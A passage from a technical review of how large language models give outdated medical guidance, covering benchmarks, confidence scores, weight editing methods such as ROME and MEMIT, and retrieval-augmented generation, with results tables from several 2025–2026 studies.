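The table in *Facts Fade Fast* supports a much weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. Random guessing among three verdicts would score about 33 against either the old or the new verdicts, and no model did much better. Six models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new ones better. With 512 questions, most of the six models' margins could be due to chance.

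A model's tendency to favor one answer could also produce these differences. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, so a model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the old verdicts but only 31% of the latest ones, without knowing any medicine. A model that always answered "supported" would look up to date for the same reason.

The full MedRevQA set gives somewhat better evidence. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The paper puts the models' cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoffs can't explain a drop that began years earlier. Questions from newer reviews may be harder, but the drop is also consistent with newer reviews having fewer mentions in the training text.

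### Successive versions of the same guideline

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced TempoMed-Bench, a 721-question test that separates outdated answers from other errors. They used LLMs to find successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, pick out recommendations that had changed, and write a question about each change. Each question names a guideline and its year and offers the current answer, the outdated answer, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

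One question describes a Korean woman with diabetes, a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2 and a large waist. Under the 2022 Korean guideline, she didn't have obesity because her BMI was below 25. The 2024 version also considers waist size or body fat, so the correct answer is that she has obesity.

The researchers tested 14 models, including these:

| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Other wrong answer | "I don't know" | Invalid reply |
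|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong medical answer, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with 64% for Llama-3.1-8B and the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong answers. The outdated answer may be more plausible than the other two because experts once recommended it. Even so, these results are better evidence of outdated knowledge than MedChangeQA provides, and they suggest that old recommendations account for most of the errors that stronger models still make.

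Answering "I don't know" was an imprecise way to avoid outdated answers. GPT-4o gave this response to more than a third of the questions, while GPT-4.1 never did. GPT-4o gave about 9 fewer outdated answers per 100 questions than GPT-4.1, but also 26 fewer current ones. GPT-5 chose the outdated answer six times as often as it answered "I don't know".

#### A slope instead of a cliff

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, roughly in a straight line, rather than dropping sharply at the model's training cutoff. They suggest that this happens because newer recommendations appear less often in the training text. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model knows a guideline just because it came out before the cutoff.

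The lack of a sharp drop also means that models did fairly well on some guidelines they could hardly have read. They may have learned of the changes from trials and expert debate, which often point to a change before a guideline adopts it. The current answer may also be easier to guess because it sounds more modern. In one question, the current answer is an electronic checklist with automatic alerts, while the outdated answer is a basic electronic checklist.

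#### Answers about the past

The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the outdated answer correct. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget older knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the models largely ignored the year and chose the same answer both times. If so, the old rule could still be in the weights.

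This result can fit with the idea that old recommendations dominate the training text, because the old version's advantage is clearest just after a revision. The current version of a guideline revised in 2010 has had many years to appear in newer writing, so it may now be more common than the old one.

In another test, researchers asked models whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that had learned when the recommendation changed would switch both answers in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases. In 78%, its answers fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined, such as always preferring the latest version.

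The 78% figure sounds worse than it is. Each case needs 54 answers, and if one stray answer is enough to make a case inconsistent, a model that gets each answer right 98% of the time would still fail about two-thirds of the cases. The percentages also suggest a sample of only about 55 cases. MedGemma-4B was inconsistent in just 35% of cases, but mainly because it agreed with both recommendations in every year for more than half of all cases.

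Newer models also have this problem. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, report that on 630 scenarios based on recently updated guidance, Gemini models with web search did much worse than when they were given the guideline. Search tools also had mixed results on TempoMed-Bench, as a later section explains.

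### Why confidence scores miss outdated answers

An outdated answer differs from a guess because it was once well supported. The training text states it often, consistently and without hedging, so the model tends to give it high token probabilities and repeat it across samples. If a model gives "stop" a probability of 97%, ten independent samples will all be "stop" about 74% of the time, and their semantic entropy will then be zero. Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, so it can miss an outdated answer that the model gives consistently.

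A simplified model shows what happens as a new rule spreads. Suppose the model's probabilities match the share of the relevant text that states each rule:

| Share of text with the new rule | Most probable answer | Its probability | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Old | 97% | 0.13 |
| 30% | Old | 70% | 0.61 |
| 50% | Tie | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | New | 70% | 0.61 |
| 97% | New | 97% | 0.13 |

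The first and last rows have the same confidence score, but only one answer is right. Uncertainty rises only while the two rules compete, so it gives the least warning just after a revision. Instruction tuning probably makes this worse by pushing probabilities towards the extremes.

An outdated answer can also come with a persuasive explanation. Huang and colleagues give the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The 2024 European guideline advised doctors to consider it and noted that tumours had shrunk in 27% of previously treated patients. The 2025 version dropped the recommendation after the drug's US approval for this cancer was withdrawn. A model could still quote the 27% accurately while leaving out the withdrawal.

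#### The few direct measurements

Few studies have measured how confident models are in outdated answers, and apparently none has done so for medical guidelines. In the closest study, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models 3,511 questions about facts such as who leads a government or coaches a team. They then tested whether various scores could identify the facts that had changed since each model's cutoff.

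| Method | Average AUROC for detecting changed facts |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| Classifiers trained to detect errors or uncertainty | 0.53–0.56 |
| Classifier trained to detect changed facts | 0.87 |

The usual methods did little better than chance at identifying outdated answers, though uncertainty helped somewhat. Checking the 20% of answers with the highest entropy found 45% of the outdated ones, whereas checking a random 20% would find about 20%. Among answers that had been correct before the cutoff but no longer were, 31% had lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

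The last row of the table is more encouraging. Elbadry and colleagues trained this classifier on the models' internal activations, using examples of facts that had and hadn't changed. The activations may reflect how often a fact changes and how recent the model's information about it is, which could explain how a model contains signs of a change that happened after its training. The researchers leave medical guidelines to future work. Guidelines may be harder, because the classifier did worse on facts that the training text rarely mentioned with a date.

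A much simpler score did better than every confidence method without looking inside the model. It uses only a fact's past rate of change, ρ times per year, and the time t in years since the cutoff:

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho t}$$

A recommendation that has changed about once every five years (ρ = 0.2) would have a 33% chance of changing within two years of the cutoff. Used as a score, this probability had an AUROC of 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. A hospital could calculate a similar score from the revision dates of its guidelines and check the answers most likely to be out of date. But the score is no help with a rule that has never changed. The N categories for lung cancer had stayed the same for more than 30 years, so their score would have been very low in 2024, just before they changed.

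## Can new medical knowledge be written into a model's weights?

Correcting an outdated answer at its source requires changing the model's weights. Developers can train a new model from scratch, continue training the existing one on new material, or edit the weights for particular facts. Tests on small models show that continued training and editing can teach a model to repeat a new treatment result, but getting the model to use that result in its advice is much harder.

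### Full retraining and continued training

Full retraining replaces every weight, so the developer can add the latest guidelines and leave out unwanted text. It is by far the most expensive option. The gradual decline in accuracy that Guan and colleagues found suggests that even a newly trained model would be weakest on the newest guidelines.

Continued training starts from the finished model and trains it further on new material, such as revised recommendations. Developers often do this with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

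$$W' = W + BA$$

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training the correction means learning only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many.

All of a model's facts share the same weights, so training on this month's changes can overwrite last month's. One defence is replay, used in a method called SEEKR, which mixes some old examples into each new round of training. Another method, O-LoRA, tries to keep each new correction mathematically independent of the earlier ones.

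### How an edit changes a weight matrix

Knowledge editing aims at one fact at a time. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat part of a layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is a list of numbers that the layer computes from the text so far, such as a question about metformin and a creatinine of 1.5. Multiplying k by a weight matrix W gives the value v, which pushes the model toward certain next words, such as "stop". ROME makes an edit in three steps:

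1. Run the model on several sentences about the subject and average the resulting keys to get k\*.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, "continue".
3. Change W so that k\* returns v\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

C summarises the keys that the layer produces on a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by k\* gives W′k\* = v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction s of the same change:

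$$s = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

If s is 0, the edit doesn't affect the other fact, but if s is 0.8, four-fifths of the change carries over to it. A question about metformin at an eGFR of 25 may well have a similar key, and the drug is still contraindicated at that level. An edit that makes the model answer "continue" for one patient could therefore produce dangerous advice for another.

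MEMIT computes many edits at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts changes to directions orthogonal to the sampled keys, which should keep s close to zero for existing facts.

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and keep the edits in a side memory. GRACE stores a list of keys, each paired with a replacement value. When a question produces a key close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the stored value. Otherwise, the model runs as before. MEMOIR trains an extra set of weights and uses a gate to determine whether to use them for a given question.

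### What an update has to achieve

An update that works on one question may fail everywhere else, so researchers test several properties:

| Requirement | Usual name | Example for the 2016 metformin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Reliability or efficacy | The question used for the update gets the new answer |
| Survival under rewording | Generality | A patient's version of the question gets it too |
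| Use in reasoning | Portability | Given a full chart, the model keeps the man on metformin |
| No damage elsewhere | Locality | Advice about other drugs stays the same |
| Retention | Retention | The new answer survives the next 200 updates |

In *MedMKEB*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested robustness, meaning whether an edit holds up when the question contains distracting or misleading text. They edited models' answers to questions about medical images. In three general-purpose models, recall was mostly close to 100%, but only 20% to 62% of answers to related questions reflected the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed most answers about unrelated images. MEND, a method that trains a small network to produce the weight changes, left more than 91% of these answers unchanged.

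Conversation can also undo an edit. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model edited to name Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist, the model's answers became confused and contradicted the edit. An edited metformin answer might fail in the same way if a user mentions the old creatinine limit, because the weights still contain related facts that support the old rule.

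### MedKIT

The most thorough medical test is *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 6,196 comparisons between cancer treatments from HemOnc.org, a database of published trials. The comparisons date from 1960 to 2026 and cover 329 conditions. The main experiment used only the 283 updates from 2025 onward, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The researchers fed these updates to five models in 48 weekly batches and compared 12 methods.

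One of the paper's examples says that FULV (fluorouracil and leucovorin) is inferior to IFL, which adds irinotecan, for colon cancer after surgery. The measure is how long patients live without the cancer returning. The example illustrates the format and isn't treatment advice. From an update like this, the benchmark produces several tests:

- **Recall:** Is FULV superior, inferior or no different compared with IFL?
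- **Rewording:** The same question in other words.
- **Reversal:** How does IFL compare with FULV? The answer is now "superior".
- **Open comparison:** Compare the two treatments in free text.
- **Treatment advice:** Recommend a treatment for colon cancer after surgery, with neither option named.
- **Locality:** A comparison for a different condition, usually in the same group of cancers.

This table shows the average percentage-point change across the five models, calculated from the paper's full results. In the last two rows, the prompt included the right evidence.

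| Method | Recall | Rewording | Reversal | Open comparison | Treatment advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKR (continued training) | +64 | +51 | +27 | −1 | 0 |
| O-LoRA (continued training) | +63 | +50 | +25 | −2 | 0 |
| LoRA-Merge (continued training) | +51 | +39 | +20 | −3 | −1 |
| MEMOIR (side memory) | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| GRACE (side memory) | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT (weight editing) | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
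| AlphaEdit (weight editing) | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
| Keyword search for abstracts | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Right abstract supplied | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |
| Correct result supplied | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |

In their discussion, Thede and colleagues give lower averages for continued training than those calculated from their full results: 49 points rather than 59 on recall, 36 rather than 47 on rewording, and 19 rather than 24 on reversal. Both sets of figures fall from recall to rewording to reversal. No method meaningfully improved open comparisons or treatment advice.

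GRACE gained 46 points on the original question but almost nothing on a paraphrase, probably because the new wording produced a key too far from the stored one.

Continued training raised the models' score on reversed questions from 40% before any updates to around 60%. About 43% of the benchmark's comparisons have the answer "no difference", which stays the same when the treatments swap places. A model that had only memorised the original labels and repeated them would therefore score about 43% on reversed questions. The trained models scored well above that, so they had learned something about the relationship between the treatments.

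#### Is the treatment advice test fair?

An LLM judge scored the free-text answers from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated strongly with those of two clinicians for open comparisons (0.83) and somewhat less strongly for treatment advice (0.64). The advice only had to be consistent with the comparison, and an answer that mentioned neither treatment could receive the middle score. A model that has learned that FULV is worse than IFL can recommend a third treatment without contradicting what it learned. A model could therefore learn some updates without any change in its advice score.

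Supplying the evidence raised the advice score by 34 to 40 points, which Thede and colleagues take as a sign that the task isn't too hard. But part of the gain may come from the fact that the evidence identifies the two treatments the question is about, while the question alone doesn't. The open comparison is a cleaner test because it always names both treatments. In that test, supplying the evidence added about 20 points and changing the weights added nothing.

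The search methods did poorly mainly because they found the wrong documents. Keyword search put the right abstract among its top three results for 40% of the recall questions and for none of the treatment advice questions. (The next section takes up retrieval as a remedy.)

#### Forgetting and damage

Adding later updates erased some of the earlier ones. Averaged over the fixed-choice questions, MEMOIR gained 48 points on new updates but lost 32 of those points on older ones. Continued training typically lost 20 to 30 points. SEEKR kept the most, with a gain of 30 points on past updates, because it replayed old examples. It could store up to 200 examples, which is a lot for a stream of 283 updates. A hospital that tracked every specialty would have far more updates to preserve, and replaying one trial result does little to preserve another.

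MEMIT and AlphaEdit did the most damage to other knowledge. Scores on neighbouring cancer facts fell by an average of 27 points with MEMIT and 38 with AlphaEdit, and broader abilities such as following instructions also deteriorated. Continued training did mild damage on average, but most of it occurred in one model. Locality fell by 21 to 31 points in Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and changed by less than 2 points in the other four models, so a hospital would have to test the exact model it planned to update.

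Side memories do less damage but are slower to run. The fast software that the researchers used for most models doesn't support GRACE or MEMOIR, and answering all the test questions for one update took roughly 100 to 500 seconds instead of 2 to 10.

#### What small models leave untested

All five models had between 4 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models are likely to have. A larger model might more easily connect a new trial result with the rest of its knowledge. Claude Opus 4.1 made better use of supplied evidence than Llama-3.1-8B on the fixed-choice questions, but the researchers didn't update Claude's weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would learn a new fact that way. Hospitals also can't use most of these methods on a closed model, because the methods require access to the weights.

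The pattern also appears outside cancer trials. When Thede and colleagues tested four of the methods on changing facts from Wikidata, recall rose by 38 to 75 points, but performance on questions that required combining facts didn't improve.

### Exam questions and conflicting results

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that even recall is difficult when the fact comes from a medical exam. For each model, their benchmark, MedEditBench, uses exam questions that the model got wrong, clinical scenarios that require the same knowledge, and off-topic questions that the model got right. Scores before editing are therefore 0% on the first two kinds of question and 100% on the last. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after single edits, using questions from MedMCQA:

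| Method | Edited question | New scenario | Off-topic questions still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| AnyEdit | 36.6% | 25.5% | 78.9% |
| GRACE | 36.0% | 29.2% | 80.7% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |

Even these low scores may overstate how well the methods work. If the test keeps the exam's four options, an edit that only made the model guess at random would raise its score from 0% to about 25%.

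Chen and colleagues suspected that inserting only the answer teaches the model too little. They had each model write an explanation of the correct answer from a reference text, then inserted that explanation instead. This raised performance by an average of 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, and helped earlier edits hold up better as more edits were added.

MedEditBench's ranking of methods conflicts with MedKIT's. In MedEditBench, AlphaEdit was the most stable method over 100 successive edits, while LoRA's accuracy fell almost to zero. In MedKIT, AlphaEdit was the most destructive and continued training with LoRA did best. The number of edits may explain part of the conflict. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, applied AlphaEdit to Qwen2.5-7B and tracked its accuracy on a general exam with four options per question.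 Accuracy was 63% before editing and the same after 100 edits. After 1,000 edits it had fallen to 25%, 28% or 52%, depending only on the order of the edits.

Settings probably also matter. Thede and colleagues trained on weekly batches and tuned each method for each type of model, while Chen and colleagues applied their edits in sequence. A hospital therefore can't choose a method from a published ranking. It also can't rely on a recall test to detect damage to the model, since Anand's edits still scored 100% on recall in models whose exam accuracy had dropped to chance.

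### Many edits at once

A guideline revision usually changes several recommendations together. Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed *MedREK*, a side memory for this situation. It stores each new fact outside the model under a key, compares each question with the stored keys, and adds a learned prompt to the input if a key matches closely enough. If none does, the model answers as usual.

Medicine makes the matching difficult because many entries differ by a single word. An earlier system, RECIPE, received a question about which drug interacts with clofedanol and retrieved the entry for camostat. MedREK learns to place questions and keys in a shared space where such entries are easier to tell apart. Here are the results with Meditron-7B on MedVersa, a benchmark that Xia and colleagues built from exam questions in 20 medical subjects:

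| Method and number of edits | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedREK, 1 edit | 74.5% | 70.5% | 100% |
| MedREK, 100 edits | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |
| RECIPE, 100 edits | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
| MEMIT, 100 edits | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |

MedREK's performance barely drops as the batch of edits grows, which is the best evidence so far that side memories can handle a whole guideline revision. But the model can still answer incorrectly when MedREK retrieves the right fact. On the project's other benchmark, MedREK retrieved the correct entry for 99.7% of the edited questions, yet the model gave the new answer only 78% of the time.

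The edits in MedVersa are also deliberately false. One changes the treatment for multiple carboxylase deficiency from biotin, which is correct, to thiamine. False answers make it easy to tell whether an edit worked, because the model wouldn't otherwise give them. But success with false edits doesn't show whether the method can keep a model current. The benchmark also doesn't test reversed comparisons or treatment advice, where MedKIT's methods performed poorly.

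### Does the format of the training material matter?

Huang and colleagues claim that the way an update is written affects how well a model learns it. They asked Qwen3-4B whether current cancer recommendations were correct and collected those it rejected, along with the answers it gave instead. They then turned this material into four kinds of training question: short answer, fill in the blank, multiple select and extended matching. An extended matching question presents several similar patients with one shared list of answers, so the model has to identify how the cases differ.

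They tested the updated models on SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cancer staging cases based on US registry records, and on HealthBench Professional:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
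| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Extended matching also performed best on models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion weights. Staging a patient means applying a rule to a case, so the result seems to contradict MedKIT's finding that updates don't carry over to reasoning.

Both findings can be true. MedKIT tests whether a model can use a single trial result in a different kind of task. Huang and colleagues trained their model on clinical cases with explanations and tested it on more clinical cases, which requires less generalization. Their results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that explanations work better than bare answers.

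It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from new knowledge. The training material covers recommendations that the model rejected for any reason, including those it had never learned. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed often, but also by 6.3 points on cases whose rules had changed less. For liver cancer, where most of the guidance the researchers checked had stayed the same, accuracy rose by 17 points. Practice at staging in general could explain much of that gain.

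The best sign of real updating comes from the lung cancer results. With extended matching, accuracy on current staging cases rose from 45% to 58%, while the score on an older lung cancer test with a largely outdated answer key fell from 33% to 23%, which is what would happen if the model had replaced old rules with new ones. But the updated model still staged more than a third of all the cases wrongly. The main experiments used a single round of training, so they don't show whether the gains would last through a year of weekly updates.

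### Does updating change calibration?

The medical studies above don't measure confidence, so the evidence on calibration comes mostly from studies of general facts. It suggests that editing makes models less confident in what they have just learned. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) found that confidence did not increase as much as accuracy. *CaseEdit* (2025) tested small models on commonsense facts. An edit moved most of the probability to the new answer but left some on the old one, and confidence in the edited fact fell as more edits were made.

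Underconfidence in a corrected answer could draw clinicians' attention away from answers that are out of date. If a hospital edits the model's metformin rule and refers any answer with less than 80% confidence to a pharmacist, the corrected answer might be referred while an outdated, unedited answer passes with 97% confidence.

Continued training may push confidence in the other direction, since instruction tuning tends to worsen calibration, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). The effect seems to depend on the content of the training material, though. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts a model already has tends to cause overconfidence, whereas new facts help calibration. That would favour training only on the recommendations that have changed, rather than on the whole guideline.

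An edited model can also get worse in ways that its calibration error doesn't show. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a cautious version of LoRA. The model's exam accuracy didn't change, and its ECE barely moved, from 0.296 to 0.299. But when Anand gave it passages that conflicted with its answers on unedited facts, it was worse than before at judging which passages to believe. In the quarter of these decisions where it was most confident, its error rate rose from 22% to 34%. Its accuracy also fell from 59% to 47% in a deliberately harsh search test, where every search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. A hospital that updates a model's weights and also connects it to a document search would depend on the model's ability to judge which documents to believe.

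Confidence methods may also fail to reflect changes in what a model has learned. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model saved at different points in its original training. It focused on whether confidence was higher for the right answer when one version got a question right and another got it wrong. For Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, confidence measured by agreement among possible answers had an AUROC of 0.89 over all questions but only 0.76 on those where the model's knowledge had changed.

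Wang and colleagues also reused confidence scores from an early version, unchanged, for later versions. On general trivia, the reused scores still had an AUROC of about 0.83 or more over all questions, because most answers stayed right or stayed wrong across versions. On questions where the answer had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, the AUROC was 0.5, the same as guessing. A hospital that rechecks its confidence scores on a full exam after an update could therefore get a reassuring result even if the scores did not reflect the update at all.

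## Does giving a model current documents keep its answers current?

Giving a model the right guideline makes its answers considerably more current. Letting the model search for the guideline helps much less. Even when given the right text, a model often leaves out part of a guideline revision.

The usual way to supply documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the model's weights unchanged:

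1. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and stores them in an index. It usually converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for passages on similar subjects.
2. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and scores every passage by its similarity to the question.
3. The program places the highest-scoring passages in the model's input along with the question.
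4. The model writes an answer, often with citations.

A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and the passage's embedding d:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

This formula does not use the passage's date. The question "Can a man with a creatinine of 1.5 take metformin?" shares more wording with the pre-2016 rule, which used creatinine, than with the current label, which uses eGFR. The outdated passage may therefore score higher.

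RAG can fail to keep an answer current at four points:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The current document isn't in the index | The hospital last indexed its drug labels in 2015 |
| The search doesn't find it | The question mentions creatinine, but the new label uses eGFR |
| It competes with other documents | The input contains the new label and three old textbook chapters |
| The model reads it but doesn't apply all of it | The answer continues metformin but omits the yearly kidney test |

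(The same technique can retrieve a patient's own records, which the next section discusses.)

### When the current document is missing

Bergamaschi and colleagues measured how much the first two failures matter. They compared editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, from December 2025 and September 2026, and wrote the 630 scenarios mentioned earlier about recommendations that had changed. Seven Gemini models answered each scenario under four conditions:

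| What the model received | Average share of answers that followed the revised guidance |
|---|---|
| The scenario alone | 70.9% |
| Web search results | 75.5% |
| The revised guideline | 85.9% |
| The superseded guideline | Well below 70.9% for every model |

Searching the web improved answers less than a third as much as supplying the revised guideline did. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or bring up older sources. The comparison is somewhat unfair to web search, though, because the answer key came from the guideline the researchers supplied. A search may find a reputable source with different advice, and an answer based on it would lose marks.

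The last row shows the risk of an old index. If a hospital indexes its guidelines once and never updates the index, a newer model could give less current answers with those documents than without them.

#### When the document is in the index but the search misses it

The same researchers also let Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five guidelines from a list of 354 titles. It picked the right one for 97% of treatment questions but only 56% of questions that asked for a differential diagnosis. The model can look up a known diagnosis by name, but many titles could be relevant when a patient has only a fever and a rash.

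Passage search can do considerably worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check every stage of a conventional retrieval-augmented system on 100 patient questions and 100 exam-style questions. For each question, they listed the facts that a good answer must include. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any of these facts, and for 31% of questions none did. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

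Irrelevant passages can make answers worse. With retrieval, GPT-4o's share of factually correct responses fell from 68% to 62%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, lost 2.6 points of accuracy on five sets of exam questions and 5.0 points on published clinical cases.

Kim and colleagues then had the model write out its reasoning and search based on that, and added a filter, trained on the experts' judgments, to remove irrelevant passages. All nine models they tested did better with these changes than with conventional retrieval, but GPT-5.4 was still about a point less accurate than it was without documents. Searching based on the model's own reasoning can also carry an early mistake into the search. In one case the model suspected parvovirus, so the search returned passages on parvovirus and none on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

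These losses are consistent with the gains from supplying a revised guideline, because exams and published cases mostly test established medicine. Strong models already know this material, so extra passages add little and can distract them. Retrieval is more useful when the answer changed recently, but recent changes are harder to find. In the cancer-trial experiments described earlier, keyword search never found the right abstract when the request was for treatment advice.

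### When the current document has competition

One possible solution is to let the model run its own searches, read the results and search again. Guan and colleagues tested this on the 721 questions in TempoMed-Bench, using ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, and Biomni, a general biomedical research agent. "Historical" questions asked what the older version of a guideline recommended.

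| Model | Search system | Current guideline | Historical guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% (−1.2) | 30.9% (+3.6) |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% (+1.1) | 29.6% (+2.2) |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% (+5.6) | 51.9% (+14.1) |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% (−3.2) | 43.6% (+5.9) |

Chance could easily explain the one-point changes on current guidelines and perhaps Biomni's three-point loss with GPT-5. ToolUniverse's improvement with GPT-5 is probably real. The larger gain on historical guidelines makes sense, because the models had learned those less well and each question included the year to search for. Even with that gain, GPT-5 got only about half of the historical questions right.

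GPT-5's 79.7% without search is nine points higher than the 70.7% in the paper's main results, apparently because the search experiment leaves out invalid replies and "I don't know". Leaving these out of the main results keeps 88.6% of GPT-5's replies, of which 79.8% were current (70.7/88.6). The same calculation gives exactly 78.1% for GPT-4.1. If search changed how often a model gave a usable answer, the rows in the table cover somewhat different questions, so the small differences between them mean even less.

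#### A guideline found and then outweighed

Guan and colleagues give an example of how search fails. A model was asked about follow-up after drug treatment for a gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer of the digestive tract, under a 2022 Spanish guideline. It first searched a guideline database and found nothing. Later searches returned the right guideline, along with Spanish guidelines from 2016 and 2017, a European guideline and a general review. The model's final answer was wrong, which the researchers attribute mainly to the conflict between sources. If so, the other documents influenced the answer more than the right one did.

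Another, simpler possible explanation is that the model found the right document but never saw the relevant page. According to the search log, it received the guideline's abstract, which doesn't discuss follow-up, and a few short extracts from search results, one of which contained a garbled fragment of the follow-up advice. A system can reduce both problems by removing superseded versions from the index and fetching the full recommendation once it has identified the guideline.

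#### When current guidelines disagree

Removing old documents doesn't help if two current ones conflict. *ARCagent* (2026), a retrieval system for clinical questions, includes a register of known disagreements about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). NICE, which issues guidelines in England, opposes graded exercise therapy, whereas IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, takes the opposite position. When someone asks "can I exercise with ME/CFS", the system retrieves both documents and presents both positions. This is better than picking whichever passage scores higher, but somebody has to enter each conflict in the register first.

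Conflicts can also depend on the patient. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) translated recommendations on SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of drugs used for diabetes and kidney disease, into formal logic and used a program to search for contradictions. It found 37 pairs that contradicted each other directly and 2,442 that conflicted only in certain circumstances, though these counts overstate the number of separate problems because one recommendation can appear in many pairs. A patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure, for example, might benefit from the drug's long-term kidney protection but be harmed by a further drop in blood pressure. A system can therefore retrieve two correct, current passages and still not have an answer.

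Guidelines also differ between countries. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios on points where the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice disagree. Without documents, the models followed the US edition 11 percentage points more often than the international one. Supplying the matching edition cut this gap to about five points, while supplying the wrong country's edition sharply reduced performance for both editions. An index therefore needs to record which country a guideline applies to, as well as when it applies.

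#### Retracted papers

A search can also return a paper that its journal has retracted. Thelwall's offline tests showed that models can't be relied on to notice this, and when they did recognise a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. But in Thelwall's check of 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, models with the full text made only 55 false claims of retraction.

That experiment didn't test search tools, which could look up a paper's status online. It is probably safest to have a program compare every paper in the index with a list of retractions before a model reads any of them.

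### When the model reads the update but doesn't apply all of it

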